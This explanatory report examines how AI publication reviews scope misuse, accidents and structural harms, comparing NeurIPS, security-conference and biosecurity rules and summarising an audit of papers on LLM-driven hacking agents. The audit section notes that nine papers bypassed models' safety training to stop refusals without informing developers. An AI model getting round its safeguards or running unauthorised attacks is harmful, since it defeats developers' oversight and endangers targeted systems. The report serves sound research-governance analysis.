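# Which risks should govern decisions about publishing AI research: misuse, accidents and structural effects

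## Publication decisions and the kinds of harm they can lead to

Publishing AI research means making it available in any form, from a paper to a working tool. Most research does far more good than harm, but a result that helps one reader build a defence may help another carry out an attack. A publication review is a procedure for deciding whether, when, in what form and to whom to release a piece of research. Its scope is the set of risks that reviewers may or must consider. A narrow scope includes only the risk that people might use the work to hurt others on purpose, while a wide one also includes careless use, faults in the technology itself, and effects on jobs or the military balance once many actors have the technology.

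### What the reviewers decide

Research usually has several parts that a team can release. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list basic results and insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. Each benefits different people. A strong scientific insight matters most to capable groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code matters more to less skilled groups, since a skilled group could rebuild it from the paper. A trained network consists of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so they matter to people who cannot pay for the training. A team that publishes the paper but withholds the code often only delays wider use, because other researchers take up the idea and make it easier to apply.

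There is therefore no single scale from publishing "less" to publishing "more". One developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested releasing papers and the overall architecture first, then an interface for trying the system, and finally the weights. That order treats the paper as the least risky thing to release, which is true for an unskilled user, but the paper may be the part that matters most to a well-staffed group that lacked only the idea.

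The audience is a separate choice. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to AI models: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through the cloud or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar list with an example of each level. People can use the image generator Midjourney v7 only through a particular application, outside programs can call Anthropic's Claude 4 through an API, and anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama 4. Making weights downloadable is the only step that nobody can undo, because a company cannot recall copies from other people's computers.

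Researchers must also decide when to publish. Computer security researchers have long told a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public, so that a fix is ready when the flaw becomes public. OpenAI borrowed this practice in 2019 when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages. A delay can also give researchers time to fix faults in their own work before they publish it.

Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that reviewers assess the family of models and methods a paper will lead to, rather than the weaknesses of one model in isolation. A paper on generating images may look harmless on its own, but later work in the same line of research may let people put celebrities' faces onto pornographic videos.

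### Four kinds of harm

Misuse is the intentional use of a technology to cause harm. In a case the press reported in 2019, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone.

Incautious use occurs when someone means no harm but neglects known or knowable dangers. In a well-known example from outside AI, a graduate student released the Morris worm, a computer worm that he meant to be harmless but that turned out far more virulent than he had expected.

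An unsafe defect is a fault in the published technology that can cause harm even when the user is careful. For example, a text generator may produce racist or sexist sentences because of quirks in its training data.

A structural effect is harm that arises because a technology changes the incentives or circumstances of many actors, even without malice or malfunction. For example, if AI made missile submarines much easier to track, a state that feared for its nuclear deterrent might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even though every system worked as designed.

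The term "accident risk" commonly covers both incautious use and unsafe defects, but definitions of an accident vary. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defined accidents broadly, as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is stricter, and counts harm as an accident only if the developers meant well and followed reasonable safety practices. A company that skips its tests and hurts someone has had an accident under the 2016 definition but not under the 2025 one. It has not committed misuse either, so a review of "misuse and accidents" that uses the stricter definition leaves out harm caused by carelessness.

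### Incautious use on the legal scale

Lawyers have long divided this middle ground more finely. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed applying the legal scale to AI: intent, known side effect (which lawyers call oblique intent), recklessness, negligence, and pure accident. The table applies the scale to an invented case in which a company runs a freely published chatbot on a health helpline and callers receive dangerous advice.

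| Step on the scale | The company's state of mind | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | It wants callers to come to harm | Misuse |
| Known side effect | It wants to save on staff, and knows that some callers will come to harm | Incautious use by the definition above, close to misuse in law |
| Recklessness | It knows that harm is possible and goes ahead | Incautious use |
| Negligence | It never looked into the danger, though a careful company would have | Incautious use |
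| Pure accident | It tested with care, and a fault that it could not have expected appears | Unsafe defect |

Incautious use falls in the middle of the scale. At its upper end is the user who knows that harm will happen and goes ahead for the money. Such a user has oblique intent, which, according to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), is roughly equivalent to acting with "knowledge" in the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law. Knowledge is the second most serious level in the Code, and oblique intent often carries the same culpability as direct intent, so a court might treat this user no more kindly than one who wanted the harm. Reviewers who count only harm that somebody aims at will leave this user out, and that is probably the hardest omission to defend in a misuse-only scope.

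Recklessness and negligence also have objective elements, because they depend partly on what a reasonable person would have noticed and not only on what the person involved was thinking. This suits publication reviewers, who decide before anyone has used the work and cannot question its future users. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) points out that users' intent is often hard to discern and may shift over time, but reviewers can still ask what precautions a sensible user would take and how many likely users will skip them.

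The scale applies to one person's conduct at a time, so the grade depends on whose conduct the reviewers are judging. The helpline failure could be a pure accident by the company but negligence by the researchers who released the chatbot without testing it. The scale is of little use for structural effects, since there may be no one person whose state of mind determined the outcome.

### How the question arose

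By early 2019, people working on AI policy usually sorted risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories are useful but together miss a great deal. They said each category focuses only on the last step of a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policymakers then concentrate on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, with chances to intervene earlier.

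Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main historical illustration was the European railway system before the First World War. Mobilisation depended on interlocking timetables, so a government had to decide quickly and could not mobilise partially. On one prominent interpretation, this helped cause a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions and uncertainty. Nobody misused the railways, and they did not break down. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example illustrates how such a harm could come about but is weaker evidence that one did.

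In their other example, incentives led to what looked like an accident. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

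Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew an easy test from these cases, which is to ask whether the danger would remain if one agent behaved differently, for example if the malicious user lost interest or the engineer took more care. If the danger would largely disappear, the misuse or accident perspective is the right guide to where to act. If it would stay about the same, because somebody else would have done the same thing under the same pressure, the cause is structural. They compare structural causes to the steepness of a slope, which may explain an avalanche better than whatever set it off.

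The 2019 article mentions prepublication review only in passing, as one of the measures people had begun to discuss because they worried about misuse. That origin partly explains the scope Dafoe chose a year later, when he and Toby Shevlane wrote about publication directly. They asked whether disclosing a piece of research would, on balance, promote or reduce misuse, and counted only harms from "direct, intentional use of the technology". They explicitly excluded incautious use, unsafe defects, and structural risks from technological proliferation (the spread of a capability to more actors), such as military instability or unemployment.

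Shevlane and Dafoe almost certainly left out unintended harms and structural risks deliberately, since Dafoe co-wrote both works. In an appendix, they sketch how the analysis could extend to unintended harms, with negligent users in place of attackers, and suggest that researchers may want to take such harms into account. There is no appendix on structural risks. They also set aside the general benefits of open science, and they warn that their framework should be one input to an assessment of publication norms, not the basis for it. A review board that relied on the framework alone would be going against their advice.

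Later work on a different problem draws the same line. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misuse, misalignment (the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend), mistakes and structural risks, but address only misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely. They leave structural risks aside because each tends to need its own remedy, and often new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply. These reasons concern who can act on a risk and do not show that the harm is small.

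### Whether the kinds can be separated

The AI researcher David Krueger sharply criticized the division of AI risks into accidents and misuse in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He was writing about human extinction, but his argument also applies to publication. Krueger expected most catastrophic risk to come from people who deploy AI recklessly under competitive pressure. He argued that calling the outcome an "accident" makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses those people, while calling it "misuse" implies that someone intended the harm, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He instead described a large number of somewhat selfish people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a big private gain. He later clarified that he objected less to the two words than to using them as if they covered every risk.

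Several commenters disagreed about the terms. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing; he thought "structural" was the term that sounded as if nobody had done wrong. Rob Bensinger doubted that "recklessness" would work better, since researchers who don't feel reckless will conclude that the warning is for someone else. Steven Byrnes defended the underlying distinction because newcomers tend to assume that any AI catastrophe must be deliberate. Much of this disagreement is about connotations. Krueger's point about the gap between accidents and misuse still holds, because a known side effect is not an accident and is not what most people mean by misuse.

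*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Krueger linked to as a good primer, had already offered an answer to the problem of overlap. It treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, not as a separate category alongside misuse and accidents. On this view, one can ask how much incentives contributed to a given risk and how much changing them would help, but it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The Uber crash was partly an accident and partly the product of incentives. In another of the post's examples, misuse has a structural cause. Researchers publish to gain reputation or because they have to, so language models spread, and somebody uses them for mass misinformation. Kilian (2024) takes a similar position in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, describing accidents and misuse as the more proximate risks, which a larger social and technical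 system influences.

Despite this reply, some structural harms belong in a separate category because, like the weakening of nuclear deterrence in the submarine example, they require neither malice nor incompetence from anyone. A reviewer who treats structure purely as a way of looking at misuse and accidents will miss such harms.

This is awkward for a review that uses a tick-box form, because forcing each risk into one box yields tidy records of doubtful quality. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) shows the difficulty on a large scale. For the version published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026, the researchers collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and assigned each risk they could code to exactly one level of intent. They coded about 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. For the rest, the source did not make the intent clear. They have not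 yet tested whether independent users would sort new risks the same way, so a review board has little reason to expect two of its own members to agree.

A board that does need categories that don't overlap, perhaps because different people handle different categories, could start from *TASRA* (2023), which sorts society-wide harms from AI with a decision tree. The first question is whether a unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology; if not, the harm goes under "diffusion of responsibility". Another branch, "willful indifference", covers harms that creators allow as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence, which is close to the case that Krueger found missing from the usual vocabulary. The questions would need rewriting for publication review, because they classify a technology's creators, while a review is mostly concerned with what readers and users will do.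 The tree has a place for every harm, but *TASRA* acknowledges that an exhaustive classification can still be useless, as it would be if harms were sorted by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

For most reviews, it is simpler to let reviewers tick more than one kind of risk on the form. Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of remedy that works, and say that their four areas are neither exclusive nor exhaustive. For a mixed case, they would primarily combine the remedies from each area involved. In the misinformation example, reviewers would tick misuse and ask who the propagandists are and whether they could have built the model anyway. They would also tick structural effects and examine the publication requirements and career rewards that put the model into circulation. If reviewers could tick only one, they would most likely choose misuse, and nobody would look at the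 incentives.

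## What existing reviews cover and what they catch

Few reviews sort harms into misuse, incautious use, unsafe defects and structural effects, so comparing the reviews means checking which harms each set of rules lists and what authors have to do about each one. In several reviews, authors are asked to consider almost any kind of harm but to take precautions only against misuse or damage done during the research itself.

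### The Partnership on AI white paper

*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from the Partnership on AI, has the widest scope. The Partnership is a non-profit that brings together technology companies, universities and civil society groups. The paper covers "accidents, unintended consequences, inappropriate applications, malicious use, or other systemic harms", and it counts blog posts and open-source code as publication. All four kinds of harm fit somewhere in that list, although the Partnership began by asking the narrower question of how researchers can share their work responsibly, given AI's potential for misuse.

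The Partnership made six recommendations. Individual researchers should report more about their work and talk openly about its consequences. Research leaders should review consequences early, while a team can still change its plans, and should praise people who point out risks. Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences a criterion of peer review and set up a separate process to decide whether a paper is too risky to publish as it stands.

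The paper's most useful idea for anyone designing a review is to separate those last two jobs. Ordinary peer reviewers would judge how well the authors had discussed the consequences, as they already judge whether authors know the earlier literature. A panel from several disciplines would judge the risk itself, because that takes different expertise. If a submission was good enough to accept but dangerous, the panel could ask the authors to cut some details, release the work in stages or give the code only to vetted people. Partnership on AI warned panels not to rely only on the authors' own list of risks, since authors would then have a reason to leave out the worst ones.

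Authors would also report what their work adds, what they intend it for and how much computing it took. The last figure is especially useful for assessing the risk of misuse, because it indicates how much computing an attacker would need to train a similar model.

The Partnership also suggested a scheme of risk levels, modelled on the biosafety levels used in the life sciences. Research would get a higher level if it made some activity vastly easier to do in bulk, involved vulnerable communities or protected characteristics, made a significant advance in a contentious field, or departed radically from common machine learning designs. Work would also get a higher level if it let machines impersonate people, or if it could infringe rights or weaken institutions. The Partnership called this list incomplete and did not define the levels.

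Reviewers could apply most of these factors without first deciding whether the harm would be misuse or structural. The list omits reliability, though, so a diagnostic program would get no extra scrutiny for failing on rare cases.

No conference or company has to follow any of this advice. Some companies review their own research, but the Partnership found that they rarely publish the details, so outsiders often cannot tell whether those reviews consider harm to society.

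### NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of broader impact. A year later it moved to a checklist. Dozens of researchers gave input on the checklist, which borrows from earlier reproducibility checklists and other conferences' ethics questions (NeurIPS, 2021). ACL Rolling Review, which runs shared peer review for language technology conferences, based its own checklist largely on this one.

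Two documents now set the scope of review. The first is the code of ethics in the main track handbook of NeurIPS (2026), under which contributors should consider whether their technology could harm people through its direct application, side effects or misuse. They should also consider whether deploying it could open security holes or cause serious accidents. Other headings cover discrimination, surveillance, deception, the environment, human rights and bias.

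The code clearly covers misuse and unsafe defects, and it covers incautious use through side effects and accidents. It covers only some structural effects. For example, contributors should ask whether their work will increase society's consumption or help people influence political processes. The code has no heading for unemployment, military stability or the spread of a capability to more actors. Its closest provision on military matters bans research whose primary goal is to make weapons systems more lethal.

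The second document is the checklist that authors attach to every NeurIPS submission. Item 10, on broader impacts, divides harms into categories close to those used here. In the 2026 template, NeurIPS tells authors to consider harms from a technology that works correctly and is used as intended, harms from one that gives incorrect results, and harms from misuse, whether "intentional or unintentional". Incorrect results are unsafe defects, and unintentional misuse is close to incautious use. Structural effects would have to go under correct and intended use.

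Two other passages make that unlikely. The first requires authors to point out a negative application only if there is a direct path to it. Someone who improves the quality of image generators should mention deepfakes, but someone who finds a better general method for training neural networks need not, even if the method lets people train deepfake generators faster. This is a sensible way to prevent pages of speculation, but it also excludes most structural effects, which usually reach people through the decisions of many others. The second passage includes making machine learning more efficient and accessible among NeurIPS's suggestions for reducing harm. A reviewer worried about proliferation would want to consider whether wider access could cause harm before accepting it as a remedy.

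Item 11, on safeguards, is narrower still. Authors state whether they have safeguards for releasing data or models with "a high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators or scraped datasets. The accompanying guidance mentions one other danger, that scraped datasets may contain unsafe images. But the question as NeurIPS words it does not cover a model with a low risk of misuse and a high risk of failing when used carelessly. Authors releasing such a model have to consider accidents under item 10, but can truthfully answer that item 11 does not apply.

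Enforcement is light. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist, but generally doesn't reject them for answering "no" or "not applicable". Reviewers can flag a paper for an ethics committee, whose members can comment on it but not reject it. In extreme cases, the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harm, which fits the Partnership's advice but mostly leaves authors to decide what to do about it.

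For example, in *Probe Before You Edit*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which language models improve candidate drug molecules step by step, and they attach a completed NeurIPS checklist. They acknowledge that someone could misuse the system to design harmful compounds, but they consider the risk limited because the user has to choose the protein that the molecule will bind to, and because a molecule designed on a computer does nothing until someone makes it. To the checklist's question about safeguards they answer "no", explaining that they discuss dual use but do not document specific safeguards for release.

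The reasoning about synthesis is somewhat persuasive. The other reason is weaker, since a malicious user would gladly choose the target. Yang and colleagues also warn that improvements in computed scores do not establish that a compound is safe, but this warning appears under limitations rather than broader impacts, so a reviewer looking for unsafe defects would have to read both sections. This single paper shows only that authors can complete the form as instructed, naming a misuse but taking no step against it.

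### The security conferences

Ethics rules at computer security conferences grew partly out of a scandal in which a University of Minnesota team deliberately submitted vulnerable changes to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without the developers' consent. Conferences responded to this and similar cases with ethics committees and, increasingly, compulsory ethics statements. The harm in the Linux case came from conducting the research rather than publishing it, which may be why the present rules deal more with test subjects and affected systems than with later readers.

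Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, compared what six leading security conferences require this year. USENIX Security has the most demanding rules. Every submission must include an analysis of stakeholders, meaning everyone the work could affect, a requirement that *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) also notes. Authors must weigh benefits against harms, describe what they did to reduce the harms, list those that remain and explain why they went ahead. Teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh set out the same kind of analysis and separate the decision to do the research from the decision to publish it. This is helpful because a team can have good reasons to do the research without having good reasons to publish it.

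Other conferences require less. IEEE S&P requires an ethics section in every paper, but most of its contents are required only in certain cases. CCS requires an ethics appendix only from papers with potential ethical concerns, according to ACM SIGSAC's *Call for Papers*. NDSS expects authors to anticipate and address the negative consequences of conducting and publishing their work. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give one or two sentences of guidance. All six conferences can reject a paper if its authors have not addressed ethics sufficiently.

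These rules contain surprisingly little about misuse, given that attackers can often use the field's results directly. Happe and Cito found no conference that requires every author to discuss dual use. USENIX Security and CCS ask for it conditionally, and the other four do not list it. Authors may still raise misuse in a general analysis of harms, but they are not required to. More of the rules cover disclosing new flaws to a product's maker first, which protects the product's users but does not address published tools that automate known attacks.

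A stakeholder analysis can in principle catch any kind of harm, because it starts from the people affected rather than the cause. In its 2025 guidelines, USENIX encouraged authors to look beyond the most obvious stakeholders, and named both tangible harms, such as financial loss, and human rights violations. The analysis works best when authors can identify the people at risk. If a technique shifts the balance between attackers and defenders everywhere, everyone is a stakeholder, and authors have little more to say.

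### Stanford's review and the biology rules

Universities have boards that review research on human subjects, but under US federal rules, those boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. This excludes most structural effects and much misuse. Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review to review such risks. Researchers applying to a participating grant programme write a statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the world, and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines then discusses the statement with them, and they cannot receive the money until they have completed the process.

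The Stanford panel reviews projects early enough to get a team to choose different data or a different design. Conference reviewers lack that influence because they see finished work, often after the authors have posted it online.

In 2021, Michael Bernstein and other founders of the review published an evaluation of its first year, when it worked with a large AI grant programme. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the inclusion of diverse stakeholders in the research plan, dual use, and the representation of different groups in datasets. A review limited to misuse would have missed all of these except dual use. Every researcher who took part in the surveys and interviews was willing to submit future projects to the review, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project.

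The second figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 37% to 77%. It also relies on reports from researchers whose funding depended on the review. The evaluation did not compare these projects with similar ones that skipped the review, so it cannot show whether the changes made anyone safer.

Biology is a good comparison because its American overseers have used two different scopes side by side. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the government on legitimate research that someone could misuse to threaten public health or national security. Partnership on AI suggested that AI researchers explore creating a similar body, but doubted how much power it would have. The biosecurity board recommended removing parts of research on H5N1 bird flu before publication, then reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody learned whether the researchers and journals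 would have followed its original advice.

Federal oversight of "dual use research of concern" has kept the same focus on misuse. It covers life sciences research whose results somebody could use to cause serious harm with little or no modification. Oversight of enhanced pathogens also covers accidental release, because a virus that a laboratory has made more transmissible can start an outbreak even if everyone involved means well. Reviewers therefore consider whether the laboratory works safely and could respond quickly to an accident or a lapse in procedure.

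In 2024 the US government joined the two in a single policy with separate categories, which was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, an executive order directed the White House science office to revise or replace the policy, and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order defines such research by what it does to a disease agent, such as making it more transmissible, not by anyone's intentions. A laboratory therefore cannot rely on the 2024 text to learn its current duties, but the contrast between the two scopes is still useful.

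Most of the accidents that biologists count happen in the laboratory. An AI team faces a similar risk when it tests a hacking program that can reach the internet. But most unsafe defects in AI research cause harm later, when other people use a model they downloaded or a method they copied. If AI reviewers adopted the wider scope of biological review unchanged, they would cover accidents during the experiment but miss those that happen during later use.

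### The scopes side by side

The table shows which harms each set of rules names. "General" means authors could raise the harm in a broad analysis, although the rules do not name it.

| Review | Misuse | Incautious use | Unsafe defects | Structural effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, white paper | Named | Named, as accidents and inappropriate applications | Named, as accidents and unintended consequences | Named, as systemic harms |
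| NeurIPS, code of ethics | Named | Partly, as side effects and accidents | Named, including bias | Partly, mainly the environment |
| NeurIPS, checklist | Named, with a further question on safeguards | Named, as unintentional misuse | Named, as incorrect results | General, and only on a direct path |
| USENIX Security and CCS, 2026 | Named, conditionally | General | General | General |
| IEEE S&P, EuroS&P and NDSS, 2026 | General | General | General | General |
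| AsiaCCS, 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Named, as dual use | General | Partly, as poor representation in data | General, as risks to society |
| US oversight of dual use research of concern | Named | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| US oversight of enhanced pathogens | Named | Named, in the laboratory | Named, in the laboratory | Outside |

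Existing reviews cover misuse most clearly and structural effects most vaguely. Even the Partnership, which puts systemic harms in scope, gives reviewers no procedure for assessing them. Its proposed risk factors come closest to one, mentioning activities that become vastly more scalable and applications that weaken institutions. A reviewer who must consider systemic harm but has no questions to ask about it will probably write only a general sentence.

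### What authors wrote in their impact statements

The 2020 NeurIPS requirement produced the first large body of evidence about what AI researchers write when a conference makes them discuss the consequences of their work. In a 2021 study, Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues sorted a sample of the statements by theme. Researchers had written about bias, privacy, the environment and labour, among other areas, and some had recommended ways to reduce harm. Their statements varied in how specific and certain they were. Researchers answering a very open question therefore raised some structural concerns, including effects on work, for which the current NeurIPS code has no heading.

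For a study published in 2022, Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected all the conference's statements and examined, among other things, how willing authors were to discuss harms as well as benefits. They concluded that a requirement to write such statements needs the right incentives, clear guidance and open deliberation. By then NeurIPS had moved to the checklist.

Both studies analysed the text of statements, but how thoughtful a statement is may not reflect whether the team changed its work, for example by removing a dangerous feature. The studies also don't show which harms later happened, so readers can't use them to distinguish accurate predictions from merely plausible ones.

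### An audit of papers on AI hacking agents

Happe and Cito audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, looking at what researchers did as well as what they wrote. The papers were on programs in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a cyberattack, such as finding a way into a system and then gaining more control over it. Security testers use these programs to find weaknesses with the system owner's permission, but anyone who obtains one can use it without permission. The programs also improve whenever users plug in a better model. Researchers in this area therefore have especially strong reason to deal with misuse.

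Happe and Cito found 35 papers by searching a database of published work and 19 more, mostly preprints, by following citations of two early papers. They left out benchmarks, advisory chatbots and tools that only generate attack code. They scored each paper on eleven points derived from the 2026 conference rules and the Menlo Report, a 2012 American report on ethics in computing research. Happe did the scoring and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models also scored the papers, and the two researchers settled every disagreement.

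| What the paper reports | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Protection of the experiment, such as an isolated test system or human approval of commands | 91% |
| The possibility of dual use | 57% |
| A concrete example or consequence of dual use | 35% |
| Both positive and negative consequences | 44% |
| An explicit weighing of the two and a decision | 7% |
| Any advice to defenders | 31% |
| Advice specific to attackers that use language models | 7% |
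| At least one concrete countermeasure against misuse | 15% |
| That better future models would increase the potential for abuse | 4% |

The gap between 57% and 15% is the main result. A countermeasure counted as concrete if the authors had reported a flaw to the people who could fix it, restricted or withheld their code for security reasons, or given defenders advice tailored to this kind of attacker. Eight papers, or 15%, met this standard. The share rises to 33% if papers that offered only general advice, such as keeping systems well protected, are included.

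The size of the gap depends on how one interprets missing information. Twenty-three papers had no information about whether their code was available. Happe and Cito calculated the most charitable case, assuming that all of these researchers had withheld their code to prevent abuse, that general advice counted, and that anyone who protected the experiment had also recognised the danger. On those assumptions, 96% recognised the risk and 70% did something about it. The true figures presumably lie between the two versions, and Happe and Cito treat an absent measure as a gap in reporting, not as an accusation.

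Authors who mentioned dual use released their code or attack prompts more often than those who did not (19 of 31 papers against 8 of 23). Perhaps people who plan to release a tool feel more need to comment on the danger. Those who mentioned dual use also gave defenders at least general advice far more often (52% against 9%). The difference in how often they offered concrete countermeasures (23% against 4%) was not statistically significant, but with so few papers the test could easily have missed a real effect.

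Nine papers also reported using tricks to get around a model's safety training and stop it from refusing, and none mentioned telling the model's developer. The conference rules on disclosure were written for flaws in ordinary software, and authors seem to regard bypassing a refusal as a step in the method.

The precautions behind the 91% figure protect the researchers' own experiment and its immediate target, and a person who downloads the program can remove them. The figure therefore doesn't show that researchers handle accidents well and neglect only misuse. The scoring doesn't cover a well-meaning tester who later runs the tool against the wrong network, or a fault that makes the tool damage a system it was meant to examine. Happe and Cito did flag four papers whose agents reached a test system over the public internet, because an accident there could affect strangers.

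The scoring also omits structural effects, though the papers do describe one. The main benefit cited in 72% of them was easing the shortage of security testers or "democratizing security". Both mean giving a capability to people who lack it, which is a form of proliferation. This may well be a net benefit, since small organisations also need testing, but the papers counted only the favourable effects.

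The audit has limits beyond its size. It covers a field where misuse is unusually easy to foresee, so its percentages can't be generalized to AI research as a whole. The auditors work in that field, and they started their citation search from two papers, one of which is their own. They excluded no paper because of who wrote it, and their criticism of bypassed refusals applies to their own early paper too. The most important limit is that they recorded what authors reported, not the effects of releasing or withholding a program. Withholding a program may have prevented no attacks because a similar one was already available, and releasing one may have helped many defenders.

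Most of the 54 papers were written before the 2026 rules, and most would have failed them, because only 37% have the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and IEEE S&P now require. The papers show little sign that earlier peer review had raised the standard. Preprints discussed ethics about one and a half times as often as published papers, although the difference was not statistically significant.

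Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will close the gap. Authors can satisfy most of them by describing stakeholders and harms. A tool tested in an isolated laboratory usually needs no ethics board review, and one that automates known attacks reveals no new flaw to disclose. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask which concrete steps prevent the harm and what remaining harm the authors accept. For papers like these, that would mean stating the conditions of release, advising defenders, reporting bypassed safeguards to the model's developer and considering how a better model would change the analysis.

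## Assessing deliberate misuse

Withholding a hacking tool prevents attacks only if attackers could not get something similar elsewhere, and releasing it helps defenders only if they can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe base their method for assessing publications on these two conditions. A reviewer estimates how much a publication would add to what attackers can do and to what defenders can do, then compares the two. The reviewer repeats the comparison for each form of release the researchers are considering, because a paper, its code and a trained model reach different people.

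The approach draws on older work about secrecy. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued in 2004 that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers fix the ones they learn about. By contrast, an army does not publish a map of its landmines, because outsiders can teach it little about them. In 2010 Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel asked when a government should publish information that terrorists could use, such as the weak points of a nuclear power plant. Their answer depended on whether the terrorists probably knew the information already and whether the government could use openness to get weaknesses fixed.

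### What attackers gain

The reviewer first considers counterfactual possession, or whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. They might discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers. They might also read it in somebody else's paper, but Shevlane and Dafoe exclude that route because they want researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to decide.

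Shevlane and Dafoe want reviewers to consider all the likely wrongdoers, not only the most capable. They accept that a state running disinformation campaigns may well employ people who could build a text generator unaided, but many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power. How much publication helps wrongdoers also depends on what the team publishes. Many groups could rebuild a program from a good description of it, but perhaps very few people outside AI research would have had the original idea.

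The reviewer then considers whether attackers could understand and use the work. Some never read research or would not understand it, and others lack something else they need. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of AI systems that design toxins, which are dangerous only if the user can also produce and distribute the toxin. Defensive research can help attackers too, because someone who knows how a detector works can design an attack to evade it.

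Attackers with very little skill cannot use a paper, and those as skilled as its authors do not need it. Publication makes the most difference to those in between, who can apply its method but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

The range of attackers who gain from a publication depends on what the team releases. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had the idea, even very capable attackers gain from reading it. Ready-made attack code also helps people with hardly any expertise. Ordinary research code and trained weights help people who could not have rebuilt the program or paid for the training.

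### What defenders gain

A publication deserves less credit for helping defenders if they would have had the knowledge anyway. If the research offers a defensive idea, the reviewer asks how easily defenders would have reached it themselves. Large technology companies often have to prepare the defences against AI misuse, and they employ many AI researchers, so they may be the most likely to find the idea anyway. If the supposed benefit is a warning, the reviewer asks whether defenders already knew about the danger. A warning is redundant when a technology has one obvious misuse, but it can be very valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody has noticed this one.

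Defenders must also be able to understand and apply the work. A bank's security department may manage this where a small charity cannot.

Three further factors apply only to defenders. The reviewer first estimates how many more people would work on a solution after publication, and then whether an effective solution exists. A superficial change may remove some weaknesses, but others are part of how the system works. Sometimes defenders can detect an attack but not stop it. Finally, the reviewer considers how difficult it would be to spread the solution. A company can change its own website's code centrally, but persuading millions of people to replace their locks or change their habits takes far longer.

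### A worked example

Shevlane and Dafoe give no formula for weighing these factors, but a simple calculation with invented numbers shows how they interact.

Suppose 1,000 people would like to misuse a new method. Of these, 50 would find it unaided, 250 could use it only if the team publishes its paper, and 400 more could use it only if the team also releases code. The remaining 300 could not use it even with both. Suppose also that everyone who can use the method attacks once, all attacks do equal harm, and defences appear only if the team publishes.

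| What the team releases | People able to attack | Share of attacks that defences must stop for misuse to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | Does not apply |
| The paper | 300 | Over 83% |
| The paper and code | 700 | Over 93% |

Without publication there are 50 attacks. With the paper there are 300 attempts, so defences have to stop more than 250 of them (83%) before misuse falls below its original level. With code as well, they have to stop more than 650 out of 700 (93%). If the team built a tool simple enough for all 1,000 people to use, defences would have to stop more than 95% of attempts.

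The results are sensitive to what attackers and defenders would have known without the paper. If 200 people would have found the method unaided, and only 100 needed the paper, then defences would have to stop just over 33% of attacks to justify publishing the paper and just over 71% to justify publishing the code. This is why people who favour openness so often argue that attackers will get the knowledge anyway. The case for publishing can be weaker, however, if defenders would also have learned what they needed without it. In the original example, if defenders would have worked out how to stop half of the 50 attacks by themselves, the paper would have to lead to defences that stop almost 92% of attacks.

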